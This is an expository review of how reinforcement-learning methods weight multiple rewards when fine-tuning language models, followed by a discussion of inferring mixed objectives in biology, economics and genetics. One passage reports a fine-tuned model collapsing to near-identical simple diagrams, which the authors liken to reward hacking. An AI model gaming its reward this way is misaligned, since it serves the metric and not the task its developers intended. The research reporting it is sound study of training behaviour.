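Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, found that increasing a reward's weight often didn't improve that reward. They trained two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. Automatic tests scored each diagram from 0 to 1 on syntax (whether it followed the notation's rules), simplicity, and faithfulness to a reference diagram. The training algorithm, a relative of GRPO, summed the three scores and normalised the sum within groups of four answers.

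Training runs used either equal weights or weights of 3/5 on one score and 1/5 on each of the others. Some runs started from a model fine-tuned on example diagrams, and others from the general-purpose model. The table shows the score that received the extra weight, first with equal weights and then with its weight raised to 3/5.

| Score with the raised weight | Llama, fine-tuned | Llama, general | Qwen, fine-tuned | Qwen, general |
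|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.926 → 0.662 | 0.664 → 0.769 | 0.888 → 0.881 | 0.875 → 0.898 |
| Simplicity | 0.934 → 0.813 | 0.885 → 0.929 | 0.923 → 0.946 | 0.920 → 0.938 |
| Faithfulness | 0.594 → 0.564 | 0.546 → 0.588 | 0.567 → 0.548 | 0.601 → 0.594 |

Rombach and colleagues conclude that giving a score more weight fails to improve it and that equal weights are the best default. They base this on the fine-tuned runs, where only one of the six raised weights helped, but five of six helped in the runs that started from general-purpose models.

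The largest failure came from training rather than from the weighted sum. When Llama was trained with extra weight on syntax, its valid diagrams scored an average of 0.68 under that weighting. The model trained with equal weights would have scored 0.86 under the same weighting, and it also produced more valid diagrams, 102 out of 105 compared with 82. Training therefore missed a much better solution for the syntax-weighted objective.

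Rombach and colleagues suggest that when one score dominates, the comparison within each group depends on one kind of difference. If a fine-tuned model's four answers barely differ in that respect, the comparison is mostly noise. This explanation would fit the formula for the advantage, but they didn't test it separately.

A simpler possibility is that the runs vary a lot. Rombach and colleagues programmed the equal-weight reward in two mathematically equivalent ways. The fine-tuned Llama scored 0.926 on syntax with one version and 0.869 with the other, while the general-purpose Llama scored 0.664 and 0.839. The gap for the general-purpose Llama is bigger than most of the changes in the table. The drop from 0.926 to 0.662 is bigger still, but the general-purpose Llama's 0.664 shows that such a collapse can happen with equal weights too. The scores also cover only valid diagrams, and the general-purpose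 Llama's apparent improvement in syntax comes from just 26 valid diagrams out of 105.

The penalty for invalid diagrams, which is separate from the weights, had a large effect on the fine-tuned Qwen. An invalid diagram normally earned a reward of −1. When it earned 0 instead, the model produced almost the same simple structure for every description. Simplicity rose from 0.923 to 0.964, while syntax fell from 0.888 to 0.750 and faithfulness from 0.567 to 0.547. Rombach and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in an unintended way. But the average of the three scores fell from 0.79 to 0.75, so the uniform diagrams weren't the best available even under the reward used to train the model.

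### Weights that change during training

Several methods published in 2026 shift weight towards rewards that a model has not yet mastered. One, by He and colleagues, weights each reward by its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. If the four answers in their example made up the whole batch, the new reward would get 99% of the weight. The first answer's advantage would rise from 0 to about 1.7, the highest in the group.

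Dividing by the mean makes the weights depend on where each scale has its zero, which also affects the product rule. In the tool-calling test by He and colleagues, who acknowledge this, the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3, so they had to shift it to calculate a meaningful coefficient.

Adding this weighting, called SAW, to GRPO raised tool-calling accuracy from 32.6% to 33.5% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 36.3% to 36.4% for one with 3 billion. Adding it to GDPO raised accuracy by 0.2 points for the smaller model and 1.0 for the larger. On summaries of Reddit posts, scored out of 20 for quality and conciseness, SAW gained 0.6 points over GRPO and 0.3 over GDPO. It added less than 3% to training time, while a rival method that compares the training steps for each reward added about 160% to 190%.

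The independent test by Zhai and colleagues gave less favourable results. Adding SAW to GDPO lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on database queries from 67.3% to 65.9% and raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 71.6% to 72.2%. The standard deviations across repeated runs were 1.7 and 0.9 points for the smaller model, so its loss could be due to chance. Zhai and colleagues had more success assigning each reward mainly to the parts of an answer that affect it. For instance, a wrong column name in a query receives most of the penalty for a wrong result. This change improved accuracy over GDPO by 1.3 points on the smaller model and 1.6 on the larger.

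Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, use the remaining room for improvement instead of the spread. Let $s_k$ be the average reward on objective $k$, rescaled so that 0 is the lowest possible value and 1 the highest. After normalising each reward separately, they replace its weight $w_k$ with

$$w_k (1 - s_k)^\gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose short answers already earn 0.95 on average and correct ones 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.75$, the weight on length relative to correctness falls to 18% of its original value.

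Leaving aside the normalisation, following these changing weights amounts to minimising a fixed total,

$$\sum_k w_k (1 - s_k)^{1+\gamma}.$$

This is the rule described earlier that raises each shortfall to a power before adding them up. Changing the weights during training can therefore change which compromise is best, as well as how quickly training reaches a maximum.

Wang and colleagues compared their method with GDPO on five sets of mathematics problems in three configurations. Their method was more accurate in 12 of the 15 comparisons, but its answers exceeded the length limit more often in 10. At most 1.7% of its answers were too long in any comparison. Each configuration had only one training run. On programming problems, the share of tests passed rose on three of four benchmarks and fell on the other.

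They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give short, correct answers, with two or three runs for most methods. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems and average answer length in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

| Method | Accuracy | Answer length |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
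| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
| Saturation-aware weighting | 49.9% | 856 |

Saturation-aware weighting was the only one of these methods to beat the original model's accuracy, and its answers were less than half as long. It was 2.5 points more accurate than SAW at the same length, with standard deviations of about 2 points for each. Its lead over GDPO was larger, but GDPO's answers were much shorter, so part of that difference may come from trading accuracy for shorter answers. Two other adaptive methods, DVAO and GD²PO, were less accurate than GDPO, at 40.0% and 39.5%, with answers of about the same length.

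The strength setting, $\gamma$, controls the same trade-off. Raising it from 0.75 to 1 increased the average correctness reward from 0.533 to 0.540 and reduced the length reward from 0.923 to 0.899. A designer could also favour correctness by giving it a larger fixed weight. The experience with translation networks suggests that the most informative comparison would be with a well-tuned range of fixed weights, but the main comparisons for both SAW and saturation-aware weighting use a single fixed weighting.

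### Combining policies instead of rewards

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) argues that adding up rewards before each training step forces the objectives to compete. Its method, PRISM, trains a separate policy for each reward, plus a negative policy that learns to produce answers that fail on any of them. The policies share one network, and a different learned prefix selects each one. To choose the next token, the system adds up the reward policies' weighted scores for each candidate and subtracts the negative policy's weighted score.

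The derivation of PRISM starts from a weighted sum of rewards, then adds a penalty for departing from a reference policy and another for failing badly on any one reward. Liang and colleagues show that the best policy for this total is a product of the separate policies, each raised to a power set by its weight, divided by a power of the negative policy. Most of the objective is therefore still a weighted sum, and the method mainly offers a different way to find a good policy. The derivation is exact for whole answers, but combining scores one token at a time is an approximation.

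In a test on science questions, the overall score combined format, accuracy, and the share of answers that met both standards. PRISM scored 62.7 with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, compared with 45.0 for the best alternative. Much of this lead came from format. On the harder questions, 81% of answers were correctly formatted with PRISM and at most 28% with the others, but accuracy was only 33.0% compared with 30.8%. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, PRISM's overall lead was 0.6 points.

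The paper also reports a lead of 8.0 points for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, but one of the averages behind this figure doesn't match its components. Recalculating that average from the listed results reduces the lead to about 2.6 points.

PRISM's clearest advantage is that users can change the weights without retraining. In a tool-calling test with rewards for correctness, format and length, Liang and colleagues gave each policy in turn a weight of 0.55 and the other two 0.25 each. Each reward's score was highest in the setting where its policy had the larger weight. Rombach and colleagues expected the same effect when they raised weights, but often didn't get it. Adjustable weights also answer part of the complaint in the scalar-reward dispute that an agent trained on a single total can't adapt when priorities change. However, PRISM needs more computation for every answer,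 because the network has to evaluate each policy at every token.

### Predicting whether two objectives conflict

A range of models or an adjustable one is useful only if the objectives conflict. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tried to predict before training whether objectives would conflict. They paired helpfulness with other qualities and measured how often the two qualities in each pair favoured different answers in the training data, and how closely their scores correlated across a starting model's own answers. They then trained models with several weightings of the two qualities and checked whether both improved.

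The predictions worked fairly well when people had scored the training data. Helpfulness and correctness favoured different answers only 3% of the time and had a correlation of 0.98, and both improved at all five weights. Helpfulness and concision favoured different answers 77% of the time, and no weight improved both. For helpfulness and complexity, the figure was 20%, and both improved at two of the weights.

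The predictions failed on data scored by GPT-4. Helpfulness correlated at 0.81 to 0.88 with honesty, truthfulness and following instructions, yet no weight improved both scores in any pair. The trained models wrote very long answers, averaging up to about 970 words, with many repeated phrases. When Tsoi and Dönmez limited repetition, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. Some of the apparent conflict between helpfulness and honesty therefore came from how the models wrote and how answer length affected the scores.

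### Averaging the parameters of trained networks

If one does need many trade-offs, training a network for each is expensive. In 2023 Ramé and colleagues proposed training one network for each reward and averaging their parameters. With parameters $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, the blend is

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_A + \alpha\,\theta_B,$$

and changing $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 should move the network from one objective to the other.

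There is no general reason to expect averaging two networks' parameters to work, because a network's output isn't a linear function of its parameters. For example, a network with two hidden units can output its input $x$ by calculating $\max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$. If the two units swap places, the output stays the same but the list of parameters changes. Averaging the two lists sets every parameter to zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

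The usual explanation for successful blends is that the networks share a starting point. If two networks begin as copies of the same trained model and change only a little, each unit probably keeps a similar role in both, so averaging their parameters still gives a working network. When networks start from different random parameters, their units don't match up in this way.

In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one fine-tuned language model to write programs, using tests of different strictness. Lenient tests used only small inputs, so a slow program could pass, while strict tests also used large inputs. On hard problems, stricter training led to fewer programs that ran out of time or memory but more that gave wrong answers. The share of problems solved hardly changed.

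Blending the models trained on a lenient and a strict reward reproduced the trade-off seen across separately trained models. Extrapolating beyond either model, with $\alpha$ below 0 or above 1, extended the same trade-off. The solve rate stayed nearly constant for $\alpha$ between −0.5 and 1.5, and fell at more extreme values as the model began to produce unreadable output. Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern with models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, although the smaller model could not be extrapolated as far.

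The match with the trade-off curve is unremarkable because it follows from how the programs are classified. Every program is correct, wrong, unreadable, or fails by using too much time or memory. If the shares of correct and unreadable programs stay constant, any fall in resource failures must equal the rise in wrong answers, so every such blend lies on the same straight line. It is more remarkable that the solve rate stayed constant and that blending moved the models steadily along the line. Running times are also direct evidence that the programs changed. At $\alpha = 2$, correct programs ran 1.14 times as fast as those from the strictly trained model, and 1.30 times as fast on problems where the strictly trained model's programs took more than a second.

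Blending has worked less well for agents that act over many steps. In Jiang and colleagues' Deep Sea Treasure test, for example, the blends fell short of the Pareto front. One possible reason is that an agent that averages two good routes may reach neither treasure.

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem in simulated control tasks, such as making a robot hop or close a drawer, by keeping a separate policy for each choice of weights. The policies share recorded experience, so training them takes less work than training each one separately, but LEMUR doesn't average their parameters. It searches only for policies that are best for some weighted sum, so it leaves out unsupported compromises by design.

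Tsoi and Dönmez trained versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model for helpfulness and harmlessness, using six weights from 0 to 1 to set the balance between the two. For five weights in between, such as 0.3, they compared a model trained directly at that weight with two shortcuts, a blend of the two neighbouring models and the nearest existing model. Both shortcuts helped to cover the range of trade-offs, but neither consistently matched direct training. They trained only one model at each weight, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

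A shared starting point is evidently not enough to make a blend as good as a directly trained model, because the models in this test had one. The way that Tsoi and Dönmez blended them may also matter. They trained small add-ons called adapters, which store each change to the network as a product of two matrices, $BA$. Averaging the matrices separately gives, for an equal blend,

$$\tfrac{1}{4}(B_1 + B_2)(A_1 + A_2),$$

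which includes the cross terms $B_1A_2$ and $B_2A_1$. This differs from $\tfrac{1}{2}(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2)$, the average of the two changes, unless the adapters have a matrix in common.

The programming results fit the shared-start explanation, and the results for helpfulness and harmlessness don't contradict it if a common start is necessary but not sufficient. Neither experiment tests it directly, because neither includes networks with different starting points. A direct test would involve training some networks from a common start and others from different starts, all on the same pair of rewards, and then comparing the blends.

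## Whether a mixture of objectives can explain a system shaped mainly by one

Engineers who train a network on several rewards know which weights they chose, but someone who sees only the finished system has to infer what it maximises from what it does, a task researchers call inverse optimisation. Suppose breeders have selected racing dogs for sprint speed, and an observer explains the dogs' build as maximising a mixture of speed and endurance. This is a mixture explanation, which attributes a system's behaviour to a weighted sum of several objectives. Whether the dogs' build can count as evidence against this explanation depends largely on the Pareto front between speed and endurance.

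### The argument from a missing gain

The case against the observer runs as follows. It is a reconstruction from standard results, not any one author's argument.

1. If the dogs maximise a weighted sum of speed and endurance, no available change in their build would raise that sum.
2. The front is smooth and curves outward, and close to the fastest build a small loss of speed buys a much larger gain in endurance.
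3. Any real weight on endurance would therefore have given the dogs more endurance than selection for speed alone.
4. The dogs have no such extra endurance.
5. So endurance has no weight, or too little to matter.

The large gain in step 2 comes from the flatness of a smooth curve at its peak. Let $\delta$ be a small change in build, such as body weight, away from the fastest build. Speed falls by about $\tfrac{1}{2}k\delta^2$, while endurance, which is not at its own peak, rises by about $g\delta$, where $k$ and $g$ are positive constants. If a unit of endurance counts $v$ times as much as a unit of speed, the weighted total changes by

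$$v g \delta - \tfrac{1}{2} k \delta^2.$$

This is positive for a small enough $\delta$, however small $v$ is. It is largest at $\delta = vg/k$, where the gain in endurance is $2/v$ times the loss of speed. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, $v$ is 1/9 and the gain is about 18 times the loss. This is why, on the quarter circle, giving the minor objective a weight of 0.1 raises it by 11% of its maximum and lowers the major one by only 0.6% of its maximum.

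A minor objective is therefore easiest to detect in its own score. On the quarter circle, a weight of 0.01 on endurance would reduce top speed by about 0.005%, too little to detect on a racetrack, but would raise endurance by about 1% of its maximum. If measurements show that the dogs' endurance differs from what speed alone would produce by no more than 2% of the maximum, the weight on endurance is at most about 0.02. Such measurements can be used to set an upper limit on the weight, but not to show that it is zero.

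The same flatness makes it risky to infer a weight on endurance from a small gain in it. If the circle continues past the end of the front, two builds are 0.6% slower than the fastest, one with more endurance and one with less, each by 11% of the maximum. Breeders who can't detect such a small difference in speed might end up with either by luck. Breeding several separate lines would help to distinguish luck from a weight on endurance, because luck would scatter the lines on both sides of the fastest build, while a weight would tend to shift them all in the same direction.

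Step 4 also counts against the mixture only if breeders had the missing builds to choose from. If no litter ever included a dog with a slightly different build, breeders could not have selected one, even if they valued endurance.

### Corners and inward curves

Step 2 fails on many Pareto fronts. On the polygon with corners at (0, 1), (0.8, 0.8) and (1, 0), moving away from the best first score gains only four units of the second for each unit lost of the first. A system at (1, 0) is therefore compatible with any weight on the second objective from 0 to 0.2. On the inward curve $\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{y}=1$, it is compatible with any weight up to 0.5. On that curve, a mixture of 60% speed and 40% endurance predicts the same dogs as speed alone, so the dogs' build is consistent with the mixture but gives no reason to believe it.

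If the Pareto front curves inward, we can still rule out a mixture when the system lies between the ends of the front. For example, the compromise at (4, 4) does not maximise any weighted sum of its two scores, so no choice of weights could explain a system there.

The best option is usually a corner when the objective is a weighted sum of the quantities chosen and the limits on them are linear. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi, 2026) proves that if the weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution and the available region is bounded, the best option is a single corner with probability one. A cone of objectives explains the choice of that corner. At the polygon's middle corner, for instance, the cone contains every exchange rate from 1/4 to 4.

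Observing the same choice repeatedly does not narrow the cone of objectives that explain it. Ahmadi and colleagues applied their method to the diets of women with hypertension and diabetes or prediabetes, using survey records and limits on nutrients. Daily records are noisy, so having more of them helps locate the underlying diet. With $K$ records, the expected error is at most $2\sigma/\sqrt{K}$, where $\sigma$ measures the noise, so a hundred times as many records cut this limit to a tenth. But even if the diet were known exactly, all the objectives in its cone would explain it equally well, so the method returns the whole cone instead of picking one objective.

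### By-products

High endurance in a breed of dog is no evidence that endurance had any weight in selection if selection for speed alone would have produced the same endurance. A large heart, for example, might help a dog both to sprint and to keep going. The relevant comparison is between the breed's actual endurance and the endurance that selection for speed alone would have produced.

Correlation between two objectives makes a small weight on one of them harder to detect. By Cunningham's formula for jointly normal scores, a small weight on the minor objective adds about $v(1-\rho^2)$ to that objective's score, where $\rho$ is the correlation and $v$ is the ratio of the minor weight to the major one. At a correlation of 0.8, the weight adds 36% of what it would add with no correlation.

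*The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) is the best-known warning about by-products in biology. A dome set on rounded arches always leaves tapering spaces between the arches, called spandrels. In St Mark's Basilica in Venice, the mosaics fit these spaces so well that a visitor might think the architects designed the arches around them. Gould and Lewontin accuse many biologists of splitting an organism into separate traits and inventing an adaptive purpose for each. They point out that even if a male tyrannosaur used its tiny front legs to stimulate a mate, this would not explain why the legs became so small.

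Gould and Lewontin's "The Spandrels of San Marco" criticises the way adaptationist biologists explain imperfect traits. When a trait looks worse than it could be for one purpose, these biologists always attribute this to a trade-off with another purpose. But a biologist who may add any objective to a weighted sum, with any weight, can account for any shortfall, so a successful explanation of this kind is weak evidence that the added objective mattered.

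The criticism does not rule out optimisation as a method. Gardner (2019) argues that biologists can use optimisation to derive testable predictions without assuming that any particular trait is an adaptation or has reached its optimum. Biologists have also disputed the tone of Gould and Lewontin's article. Queller (1995) criticises the article as a "rhetorical programme" in *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox*. The claim that something is a by-product also needs support. For the dogs, it would help to show that breeders who never measured endurance still produced dogs with as much of it.

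Selection for one objective can also produce a system whose behaviour follows another. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) discusses freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water each day. They respond mainly to light, as experiments with artificial light can show, but the evolutionary advantage of moving probably comes from something that varies with light, such as avoiding predators. If an experimenter used lamps to make the dark water the dangerous place, the plankton might well still respond to the light and swim into the dark water. An observer who knew only that selection had favoured safety would wrongly predict that they would avoid it.

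### Changing the conditions

The most useful observations are choices in which the two objectives conflict. A breeder's choice between a faster dog and one with more endurance tells us about the exchange rate between the two traits, but the choice of a dog that beats its rival on both does not. The table shows four imaginary choices between speed and endurance. The rate is the number of points of speed that one point of endurance is worth to the breeder.

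| Faster dog's lead in speed | Slower dog's lead in endurance | Dog the breeder keeps | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | Faster | At most 2 |
| 1 | 2 | Faster | At most 0.5 |
| 1 | 5 | Slower | At least 0.2 |
| 3 | 5 | Slower | At least 0.6 |

Any rate between 0.2 and 0.5 fits the first three choices, a much narrower range than any one of them allows alone. No rate fits all four, so no fixed weights on these scores explain the breeder's behaviour. If the breeder had kept the faster dog every time, the rate could be at most 0.2, and only choices offering more endurance per point of speed could lower this limit.

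The objectives themselves may also be unknown. Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Learning for Sensor Networks*, consider how radar operators could tell whether a group of drones is coordinating, in the sense of maximising a weighted sum of the drones' separate objectives. A single observation is always consistent with coordination, because one can give a single drone all the weight and invent an objective for it that the observed movement maximises. The claim becomes testable only if the same objectives and weights must explain the group's responses to several different constraints.

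Economists developed the test that Snow and Krishnamurthy use in order to study consumers. Let $\beta_t$ be the quantities that a consumer buys at time $t$ and $\alpha_t$ the prices. Some well-behaved objective explains all the purchases if there are numbers $u_t$ and $\lambda_t > 0$ such that, for every pair of times $s$ and $t$,

$$u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t\, \alpha_t \cdot (\beta_s - \beta_t).$$

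Here $u_t$ is the utility of the purchase at time $t$. If the consumer could have bought $\beta_s$ at time $t$ for less than they paid for $\beta_t$, the last term is negative, so $u_s$ must be lower than $u_t$. If they could also have bought $\beta_t$ at time $s$ for less than they paid for $\beta_s$, then $u_t$ must be lower than $u_s$, which is a contradiction. In the version for groups, each member must pass the test separately. Passing shows that some set of objectives fits the data, but not that an observer's proposed objectives are the right ones.

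*Giving According to GARP* (Andreoni and Miller, 2002) reports a test of this kind on generosity. In it, 176 economics students each divided tokens between themselves and an anonymous student eight or eleven times. A token's value to each of the two ranged from one to four points and changed between divisions, so giving the other student one point meant giving up between a quarter of a point and four points.

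Only 18 of the students broke any of the consistency rules, and all but three of the 176 fitted a stable preference exactly or nearly so. The test was fairly demanding, since 78% of simulated students who chose at random broke the rules over eight divisions and 95% over eleven. Three groups followed a simple rule exactly:

- Forty students kept everything. This fits a weight of zero on the other person's payoff.
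- Eleven gave every token to whoever would get more points from it, which maximises the plain sum of the two payoffs. Their exchange rate was one to one.
- Twenty-five always made the two payoffs equal, as if maximising the lower one.

No fixed weights explain the last group's choices. The possible payoffs from each set of tokens lie on a straight line, and a weighted sum can select a point between the ends of that line only if the weights match its slope. Since the slope changed from one set to the next, the weights would have had to change too. The students' choices were consistent enough to come from a single objective, but not one that was a weighted sum of the two payoffs.

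The choices of the forty students who kept everything are harder to interpret. The best offer in the first four sessions turned each point given up into three for the other person. If the students valued points at a constant rate, keeping everything shows only that they valued a stranger's point at most a third as much as their own, which leaves room for considerable generosity. If they instead valued each payoff by its square root, a student with 40 tokens on these terms would pass at least one if the weight on the stranger were more than about 0.046 times the weight on themselves. Keeping everything is therefore consistent with a large weight on the stranger if value is constant per point, but with almost none if value follows the square root, because square roots turn a straight Pareto front into an outward-curving one.

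Andreoni and Miller also looked for negative weights. They offered some students choices in which both payoffs rose or fell together, and 23% were willing to give up some of their own money to reduce the other person's. An observer who assumed every weight was positive or zero would have missed this.

### Whether the number of objectives is only a matter of description

A critic could object that the dispute is only about words. Any weighted sum is a single objective, and objectives that look single often have parts. Profit, for example, is revenue minus costs, and reproductive fitness depends on both surviving and having offspring. There may then be no fact about whether a system maximises one objective or a mixture of two.

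The exchange rate between objectives is a testable claim, even though the objection is right about the number of objectives. A firm that maximises profit will give up one euro of revenue to save two euros of costs, but not two euros of revenue to save one. Saying that the firm values revenue and low costs equally, euro for euro, is just another way of saying that it maximises profit, and no experiment could distinguish the two descriptions. Saying that a euro of costs counts twice as much as a euro of revenue leads to a different prediction. Likewise, explaining the dogs by "a mixture of speed and endurance" predicts little until the observer specifies an exchange rate.

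A stable exchange rate is therefore a good reason to take a mixture seriously, but it is a poor test of whether there is one objective, because a single fixed objective can produce rates that change. Suppose an animal has a 50% chance of surviving to breed and would then have four offspring, for an expected total of two. Raising its chance of survival to 60% would bring the expected total to 2.4, and so would having 0.8 more offspring if it survives. If the animal would instead have eight offspring, the same improvement in survival would be worth 1.6 more, so the rate doubles even though the objective is still the expected number of offspring.

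Measuring both components in percentages removes the problem, because a 20% rise in survival is always worth the same as a 20% rise in offspring. Whether the exchange rate between them is stable therefore depends on the scale, and so does whether a Pareto front curves inward. An observer who can pick the scales after seeing what the system chose has much more freedom to make a mixture fit, so the scales need to be fixed before the test.

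A single objective can even make the weight on a component, such as risk, change sign. *What is the objective?* (Collins, 2011) describes a model by Paul Rubin and Chris Paul in which a man's utility is the number of mates he can attract, and he needs a certain income to attract the first. If that income is 50, a man with a safe income of 40 does better to gamble it on a 30% chance of 100, because 40 attracts nobody, even though the gamble lowers his expected income to 30. A man with a safe income of 60 should refuse a 60% chance of 120, even though it would raise his expected income to 72, unless 120 is enough to attract a second mate.

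An observer who tried to explain both men by a mixture of expected income and safety would find a negative weight on safety for the first man and a positive one for the second. Rubin and Paul's model is a hypothesis, so it does not show that men really behave this way. But it does show that when the exchange rate is unstable, the system may still have a stable objective, and the observer may have chosen the wrong components.

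One can also judge a mixture by how useful it is. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, note that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter than step-by-step accounts, need less computation, and suggest hypotheses. Adding an objective makes an explanation longer, which is worthwhile if the observer fixes the objective's weight in advance and it then improves predictions under new conditions. For the dogs at a corner of the Pareto front, the mixture makes the same predictions as speed alone, so there is no reason to prefer it until someone finds conditions under which the predictions differ.

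### Systems whose parts pursue different objectives

Some systems consist of parts that each pursue their own objective, and a mixture of those objectives can fail to explain what the system does. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, their payoffs are (3, 3), and if both defect, they are (1, 1). If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. If both reason this way, they end up at (1, 1). Maximising a mixture of their payoffs would not lead to this outcome, because (3, 3) is better for both.

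Mutual defection is dominated by mutual cooperation, which has three times the weighted total under any positive weights, so no such weights can explain mutual defection as a choice by the pair. Giving one player zero weight doesn't help either, because the best outcome for the other player is then (5, 0) or (0, 5). Mutual defection has the highest total only if both weights are negative. With a weight of −1 on each payoff, for example, its total is −2, the highest of the four. An observer who fitted the weights by computer might therefore conclude that the pair wanted both players to do badly, when in fact each player maximised their own payoff.

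A similar mistake can occur even if nobody's choice is dominated. In an example from Dong and Zeng (2018), *Inferring Parameters Through Inverse Multiobjective Optimization*, many people choose combinations of two costs and want both to be low. The available combinations form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−0.2, 1.2) and (1.2, −0.2). Half choose points towards the second corner, and the rest towards the third. Weights of 6 to 1 on the two costs explain the first half's choices, and weights of 1 to 6 explain the others'.

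Suppose an analyst treats all these choices as noisy copies of one decision. Their average is (0.375, 0.375), which lies inside the triangle, where a choice is optimal only for someone who cares about neither cost. If the analyst requires a point on the triangle's edge, the best fit is (0.5, 0.5). That point is optimal only for someone who wants both costs to be high, the opposite of what everyone in the example wants.

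Couples are a real case between a single decision-maker and the prisoner's dilemma. Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, analysed surveys of household spending in Canada. One of their tests checks whether the price of one good affects demand for a second good as much as the second good's price affects demand for the first. The two effects should be equal in a household with a single fixed objective, after compensation for the change in purchasing power. People living alone passed this test, but couples failed it. Couples also failed a test of whether their spending depends only on their total income, and not on which partner receives it.

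The couples did pass tests of a model in which their choices are Pareto optimal for the two partners and the weight on each partner can change with prices and incomes. A couple's spending can therefore be Pareto optimal without fitting any fixed weighting of the partners' interests. Passing shows only that the data did not contradict this model, so it is weaker evidence than the failure of the fixed objective.

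#### Conflict between genes in one organism

Biologists often treat an organism as if it were an agent trying to maximise its fitness. Okasha argues that this makes sense only if the organism has "unity of purpose", meaning its traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal. One of his exceptions is the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. Some males carry genes on the X chromosome that kill sperm carrying a Y chromosome. These males produce far fewer viable sperm than normal, which is bad for the fly, but all the surviving sperm carry the X chromosome with those genes.

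Describing the fly as maximising a mixture of its own reproduction and the spread of its X chromosome hardly explains the whole fly. The X chromosome would need a large weight to explain the lost sperm, but most of the fly's other traits, such as its mating behaviour, serve its reproductive success and give no evidence of any extra weight. The mixture would therefore need one weight for sperm production and another for everything else. It is simpler to say that the genes on the X chromosome spread at the expense of the fly's other genes.

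Okasha's other real example is an ant infected by a liver fluke. The ant forages normally, but each evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. The fluke needs to get inside a sheep to complete its life cycle. Okasha says the ant seems to pursue two incompatible goals at once. The climb makes sense as part of the fluke's reproduction, not as a compromise among the ant's own interests.

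Genes can conflict even when they have the same sequence and sit at the same place on a pair of chromosomes. *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* (Ågren and Patten, 2022) discusses David Haig's theory of imprinted genes, whose activity depends on which parent they came from. Suppose a gene makes a fetus draw more resources from its mother, leaving less for her later children. The copy from the mother has an even chance of being in each of those children, but the copy from the father has no chance if other males father them. A later child therefore counts half as much as the fetus in selection on the mother's copy, and not at all in selection on the father's.

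No single exchange rate between the fetus and its future siblings can represent the interests of both the mother's and the father's copies of a gene. Haig's model predicts that, for a gene that promotes growth, the mother's copy will be silenced and the father's will stay active, and the evidence largely supports his theory. Conflicts of this kind might also produce dominated outcomes. If one gene speeds up growth, another slows it down and both effects use energy, the fetus could reach the same size using less energy if both effects were weaker. No mixture of the two genes' interests would then explain the result, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

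Ågren and Patten describe such conflicts as ever-present in sexually reproducing organisms with complex cells. Okasha accepts that they are widespread but argues that organisms have evolved effective ways to suppress them, such as a fair division of chromosomes among eggs and sperm. If so, treating the organism as one agent is a close approximation for most traits. These views are compatible, because a conflict can exist in every organism and still affect only a few of its traits.

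In a review of Okasha's earlier book, *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Robert A. Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees, so it is unclear how much internal conflict would rule out treating an organism as an agent. One example is a flowering plant whose mitochondrial genes stop it from producing pollen. Wilson suggests that a biologist could still treat the plant as an agent and say that it "tolerates" being male-sterile.

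This is possible, but it has the same weakness as adding an objective to account for a shortfall, because tolerance gives no reason to expect this particular loss. Plants usually inherit their mitochondria only through the seed parent, so stopping pollen production doesn't reduce the transmission of mitochondrial genes. If those genes explain the loss, mutations causing male sterility should spread more easily in mitochondria than in the nucleus, whose genes also travel in pollen.

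## Testing mixture explanations in biology and human movement

An observer who already knows the objectives, as with the racing dogs, only has to find their weights. Biologists and movement scientists usually have to infer the objectives too. One research programme has tried to infer them from the shapes of related species, and another from how people move their arms. Both reported evidence of several objectives, but both results have since become less certain.

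### Why trade-offs should produce lines and triangles

*Evolutionary Trade-Offs, Pareto Optimality, and the Geometry of Phenotype Space* (Shoval, Sheftel and colleagues, 2012) proposed a way to infer what tasks organisms face without measuring how well they perform them. The method plots organisms by their traits, such as beak length, instead of by their performance. It assumes that each task has a single best combination of traits, called its archetype, and that performance at the task falls as an organism's traits move away from the archetype.

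Suppose there are two tasks with archetypes $a$ and $b$, and an organism's traits $v$ lie off the straight line through them. Let $p$ be the point on the line closest to $v$. By Pythagoras' theorem,

$$\|v-a\|^2 = \|v-p\|^2 + \|p-a\|^2, \qquad \|v-b\|^2 = \|v-p\|^2 + \|p-b\|^2.$$

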